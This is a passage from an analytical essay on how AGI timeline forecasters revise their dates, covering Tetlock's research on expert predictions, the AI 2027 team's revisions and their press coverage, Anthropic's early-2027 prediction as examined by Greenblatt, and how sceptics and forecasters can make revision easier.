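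Even a large asymmetry wouldn't identify a motive, because the same person usually has several. A critic can blame a safety researcher's funding if she responds more strongly to breakthroughs, or fear if she responds more strongly to disappointments. Since motivated reasoning could explain either response, observing one of them doesn't support that explanation.

Motivated reasoning would be easier to detect in a forecaster whose motives changed while the evidence didn't. Kokotajlo moved his median to 2027 around the time he joined OpenAI in 2022, perhaps because working there made him want an early date, or perhaps because his new colleagues knew more about unreleased systems. He still gave 2027 in January 2025, after he had left the company. He seems to have believed that date, since he wrote in February 2024 that he expected to need his money within about three years because of AGI. One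 person's history can't rule out a motive, especially when leaving OpenAI gave him new reasons to warn about the company.

A better test would use the laboratory's control task. Researchers could ask AI company staff, safety researchers and sceptics to forecast both AI progress and something in which they have no stake, such as the price of hydrogen, and show them all the same results. If a group updates unevenly on both subjects, its wishes about AI are not the cause. If it updates unevenly only on AI, and the group with the opposite interest is uneven in the opposite direction, motivated reasoning becomes a much better explanation than it is now.

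## Do public commitments make it harder to move a forecast later?

Public commitments probably make forecasters slower to give up any date they have defended, whether it is early or late. But they don't prevent revision. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland moved their AGI dates later within months of publishing the scenario "AI 2027", although newspapers treated the change as a failed prophecy. There is less evidence on AI company leaders and sceptics, because few state forecasts precisely enough for anyone to detect a revision.

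### The ratchet argument

According to the ratchet argument, a forecaster who has tied an AGI date to a title, a company's strategy or her own reputation will find it easier to move that date earlier than later. If she moves it from 2030 to 2028, she seems to have seen early what others are only now noticing, whereas if she moves it to 2033, she seems to be admitting a mistake. She may therefore announce earlier dates readily and put off announcing later ones. Unlike motivated reasoning, this doesn't require her to want AGI to come soon.

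The argument assumes that the forecaster began with an early date. A sceptic who has spent years telling audiences that AGI is decades away would be embarrassed to move his forecast earlier, not later. Commitment alone should therefore make people resist any move away from the position they have defended. It would bias published forecasts towards early dates only if most people who publish forecasts had committed to early dates.

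A public commitment to an early date can also delay a revision by a few years at most, unless the forecaster replaces it with another date just as near. If AGI hasn't arrived by 2028, anyone who said 2027 will need a new forecast, while those who said 2060 may never have to revise theirs.

### How experts defend failed predictions

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost 20 years collecting experts' predictions about politics and economics and comparing them with what happened. Collins reviews the resulting book in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*. The experts typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years of experience. For each question, they divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. They barely did better than someone who gave every outcome an equal chance.

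Tetlock distinguished "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything, from "foxes", who combine many smaller ones. When a result surprised them, foxes updated their beliefs by about 59% of the amount Bayes' rule required, and hedgehogs by only 19%. In some exercises, hedgehogs updated in the wrong direction.

Suppose a forecaster is 80% sure that current methods will soon lead to AGI. The chance that a company will release a reliable office agent this year is 90% if she is right and 40% if she is wrong. The year ends without one. By Bayes' rule, she should now be only 40% sure. If she revises as little as Tetlock's foxes did, she will still be 56% sure, and if she revises as little as his hedgehogs did, she will be 72% sure.

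The experts had several excuses for their failed predictions. Many said they had nearly been right, though almost none made the same allowance for their rivals. Others said they had made "the right mistake", because the opposite mistake would have been worse. Some hedgehogs argued that they were wrong only about timing, because the questions covered too short a period and irreversible trends would eventually prove them right. But the hedgehogs held opposing ideologies, so at most a few of them could have been right about the long run. Even when Tetlock scored them more leniently to allow for such excuses, the hedgehogs still did worse than the foxes.

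Being wrong only about timing is an especially weak excuse for a missed AGI timeline, because the forecast was about timing. A forecaster can still claim credit for correctly predicting the order of events, but that is a separate prediction.

Hedgehogs of every ideology resisted contrary evidence, so Tetlock's results give no reason to expect AGI forecasters to resist only disappointments. The experts clung to their views even though, as Collins points out, they were filling in a survey with no serious stakes and no risk of public shaming. Speaking publicly may make people cling harder, but Tetlock's figures don't measure this effect.

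### *AI 2027* and the delayed prophecy

*AI 2027* is a good test of whether public commitments make it harder to move a forecast later, because its title contains the date. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalls that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. By publication in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. Astral Codex Ten announced the scenario under the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

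The title therefore stayed the same after the forecast behind it had changed. But Kokotajlo had already moved his forecast later two months before he published. If public commitments made this much harder, he should have stayed at 2027. He moved it later three more times by January 2026.

Newspapers made those revisions look like a retreat. The Guardian's report spread widely. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* described a "doom timeline" running about three years late.

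In its reply, the AI Futures Project accused the press of three kinds of error:

- The Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror implied that the team had been confident that AGI or a similar milestone would arrive in 2027.
- The Guardian, The Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror compared the team's old *most likely year* with a date from its new forecasting model, which ran with every input at its median value. The Washington Post also compared the old most likely year with Kokotajlo's new median.
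- The same four newspapers treated the forecast that the project's website displayed by default as Kokotajlo's, although it used Lifland's inputs.

The most likely year in a forecast can be far from the median. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI an 8% chance of arriving in 2026, 18% in 2027, 14% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the other 50% thinly over later years. Her most likely year is 2027, but her median is the end of 2029. If she moves the whole forecast one year later, her median becomes the end of 2030. A reporter who compares this new median with her original most likely year, 2027, will report a three-year delay when the forecast moved by only one year.

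Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian summary of the Guardian story, did include the distinction, mentioning that 2027 was only the most likely date and that some members of the team expected later ones. Its headline still said the end was coming later.

The story became less accurate as others repeated it. In October 2026, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2034 that January. His median had actually moved from 2028 to December 2030 since the scenario came out. The Independent gave 2034 as the new model's date for superintelligence, a more advanced milestone. By October, Kokotajlo had moved his AGI date earlier again.

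The project accepted some of the blame because it had not prominently displayed its old medians or its new most likely year. It changed the website to show Kokotajlo's forecast by default. In November 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) also added a note to *AI 2027* saying that 2027 had been their most likely year and their medians had been somewhat later.

The record supports the clarification, because Kokotajlo had publicly given 2028 as his median in February 2025. But a clarification that appears seven months after publication, when progress has fallen behind the scenario, can look like one of the excuses Tetlock heard. He found that many experts remembered giving higher probabilities to what happened than they really had. The AI Futures Project's reply also stressed that its members still expected AGI eventually and perhaps soon, which is close to the excuse that only the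 timing was wrong. They did not use it to avoid a revision, since they gave new dates and graded their old predictions.

They may have found it easier to revise because they weren't alone. Antena 3 quotes Malcolm Murray, an expert on managing AI risks, as saying that many other people had moved their dates later over the previous year. A forecaster who revises along with everyone else has less to explain. The headlines may have had more effect on people who saw them and decided not to publish a date, but nobody can count those people.

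### Amodei's and Anthropic's dates

Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, have tied an early date for powerful AI to the company's advice to the US government. In March 2025, when announcing its recommendations to the White House's science office for a national AI plan, the company wrote that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". Ryan Greenblatt examined this prediction in autumn 2025 in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*. He knew of no other AI company with an official AGI date.

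The table shows how the stated dates developed.

| Date | Speaker | Milestone | Stated timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Amodei | AI that seems like a well-educated person in an hour's conversation | Could be two or three years away |
| October 2024 | Amodei | Powerful AI | Could come as early as 2026, or take much longer |
| February 2025 | Amodei | A "country of geniuses in a datacenter" | Possibly 2026 or 2027, almost certainly by 2030 |
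| March 2025 | Anthropic | Powerful AI | Late 2026 or early 2027 |
| September 2025 | Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic | Powerful AI | Roughly the same |

Critics have complained that in 2025 Amodei still put AGI two or three years away, as he had in 2023. A forecast that keeps moving back like this never reaches the date when someone could check it. The usual example is Elon Musk, who said almost every year from 2015 to 2025 that fully self-driving Teslas were about a year off.

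A forecast that stays the same number of years away isn't always a sign of bias, since a median can move later simply because time passes without AGI. But that explanation becomes hard to believe sooner when the forecast is for a nearer date. If a forecaster says every year that AGI has an even chance of arriving within a year, those forecasts imply about a one in a thousand chance that it won't arrive in ten years. A forecaster whose median is two and a half years away, by contrast, should give a 66% chance that AGI won't arrive in the next 18 months.

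Amodei's first statement and the one in February 2025 were only 18 months apart. He had also changed the milestone from making conversation like an educated person to doing original research at the level of a Nobel laureate, which is much harder, though one critic objected that he had never explained the difference. Anthropic kept the same date between March and September 2025, so by September the date was half a year closer.

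A commitment can also become firmer when it is restated, as the March announcement shows. Anthropic attributed its expectation to Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, but the essay said only that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" and might take much longer. The document Anthropic submitted was also more cautious than the announcement, saying that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", though it did state flatly that powerful AI would arrive during the current administration. Greenblatt thought this implied a probability of perhaps 80% by January 2029, which would be compatible with only about 25% by early 2027. Someone who had read only the announcement would have expected a higher probability for early 2027, and would see a bigger failure if that date passed without powerful AI.

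Greenblatt gave the prediction about a 6% chance. To make it testable, he interpreted powerful AI as systems that could automate nearly all AI research, most remote scientific research and the vast majority of remote white-collar work. He would count the prediction as clearly false if AI systems obviously couldn't do any of these by the start of July 2027.

He also worked out what should happen along the way if Anthropic was right. He took the schedule in *AI 2027* and compressed it to about 60% of its length:

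| Date | What AI should be able to do |
|---|---|
| March 2026 | Make research engineers 1.8 times as fast, and usually complete tasks that take an engineer a day |
| June 2026 | Make them almost three times as fast, and usually complete two-week tasks |
| September 2026 | Make them about five times as fast, and usually complete tasks that take many months |
| December 2026 | Do virtually all research engineering |
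| February 2027 | Do virtually all AI research |
| March 2027 | Meet the definition of powerful AI |

Greenblatt expected December 2026 to look much like the March row. In August 2026, Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making software engineers at AI companies about twice as fast, which was ahead of Greenblatt's forecast but behind the schedule. Greenblatt had written in advance that a result between the two should probably move him earlier and Anthropic later. If Anthropic was following this schedule, it would have been wrong to treat the strong models of 2026 as confirming its date.

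METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace that November makes the comparison less certain. Greenblatt had guessed that engineers might need to work ten times as fast for AI progress to speed up by about 70%, and the AI Futures Project interpreted METR's figures as showing a speed-up of about that size. That is hard to reconcile with Kokotajlo's estimate for August, so at least one of these numbers is probably very inaccurate.

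It is also unclear whether Amodei lengthened his timeline in 2025. According to FutureSearch's comparison he did, but Greenblatt knew of no public evidence of it that autumn. FutureSearch's rounding of dates may explain the difference. If Amodei did lengthen his timeline, his public commitment didn't prevent it. If he didn't, the commitment may not be the reason, since his forecast date was still more than a year away.

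An official date may be harder to revise than a personal one, because an employee who changes her own forecast can't change her employer's. Greenblatt knew of nobody at Anthropic except Amodei and Clark who expected powerful AI so soon, although many of their colleagues expected it only somewhat later. He thought a single miss on a 50% forecast should not count heavily against the forecasters, provided they admit the miss and revise.

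### Sceptics and what would count

Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, have committed themselves mainly to a view about methods, having long argued that language models alone will not produce human-level intelligence. Marcus called *AI 2027* "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo", according to The Independent, and was almost as harsh about GPT-5. In neither remark did he give a date for AGI or name a result that would change his mind, so we can't use them to tell whether a later breakthrough moved his forecast.

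A forecaster can maintain a claim about methods after almost any breakthrough short of AGI. Suppose a sceptic says in 2022 that language models can't reason and will therefore never win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. When one does in 2025, she might become less sure that language models can't reason. Or she might defend her claim by saying that the winner was a new kind of system, or that olympiad problems don't require reasoning after all. Either defence could be correct, but she could give one of them after any result. If she had said all along that olympiad problems were a poor test, she would have nothing to retract.

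Changing what counts as AGI can be a sincere response to progress. Antena 3 quotes Henry Papadatos, who runs the French organisation SaferAI, as saying that the term made sense when AI systems were narrow but means less now that they are fairly general. But a forecaster who predicted an early date can also avoid admitting a miss by loosening the definition when that date arrives. Greenblatt's criteria for July 2027 would make that harder for Anthropic.

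Some sceptics retract their claims publicly, as Andrej Karpathy did when he praised AI agents two months after calling them "slop". But he was retracting a judgment about a product he could test in a day, rather than a forecast.

### Making revision cheaper

Forecasters can make revision less embarrassing by committing to regular updates instead of a particular AGI date, as Lifland and colleagues do. When readers expect an update every few months, moving the date later is routine, and the forecaster doesn't have to decide whether the news is bad enough to announce. But the schedule isn't strict. The project's update for the second quarter of 2026 came out in mid-August because its members had been busy with other publications and changes to their model. A forecaster could use the same flexibility to postpone an awkward update.

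Greenblatt went further and said in advance how he would respond to different outcomes in 2026. If the year went as he expected, he would move his forecast slightly later. If progress was clearly slower, he would move it later still. If progress matched the fast schedule through June, he would move his median for full AI R&D automation earlier, to around mid-2029. After he published these rules, ignoring a disappointment would have been more embarrassing than responding to it. When several models exceeded his expectations, he moved his date earlier, as he had said he would.

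Explicit probabilities also make a forecast easier to revise, but only if people read them. A forecaster who gave AGI an 18% chance of arriving in 2027 isn't proved wrong if it doesn't arrive that year. But newspapers reported the *AI 2027* team's forecast as a prophecy even though the team had stressed its uncertainty. A reader of the AI Futures Project suggested a fixed vocabulary in which each phrase, such as "likely", stands for a set range of probabilities.

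Precise forecasts make mistakes easier to see, so a forecaster who mainly wants to protect her reputation does better to stay vague. Greenblatt gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, even though he thought it very unlikely to come true. If critics mock only the people who publish dates, fewer people will publish them, and those who stay vague will never have to revise their forecasts.
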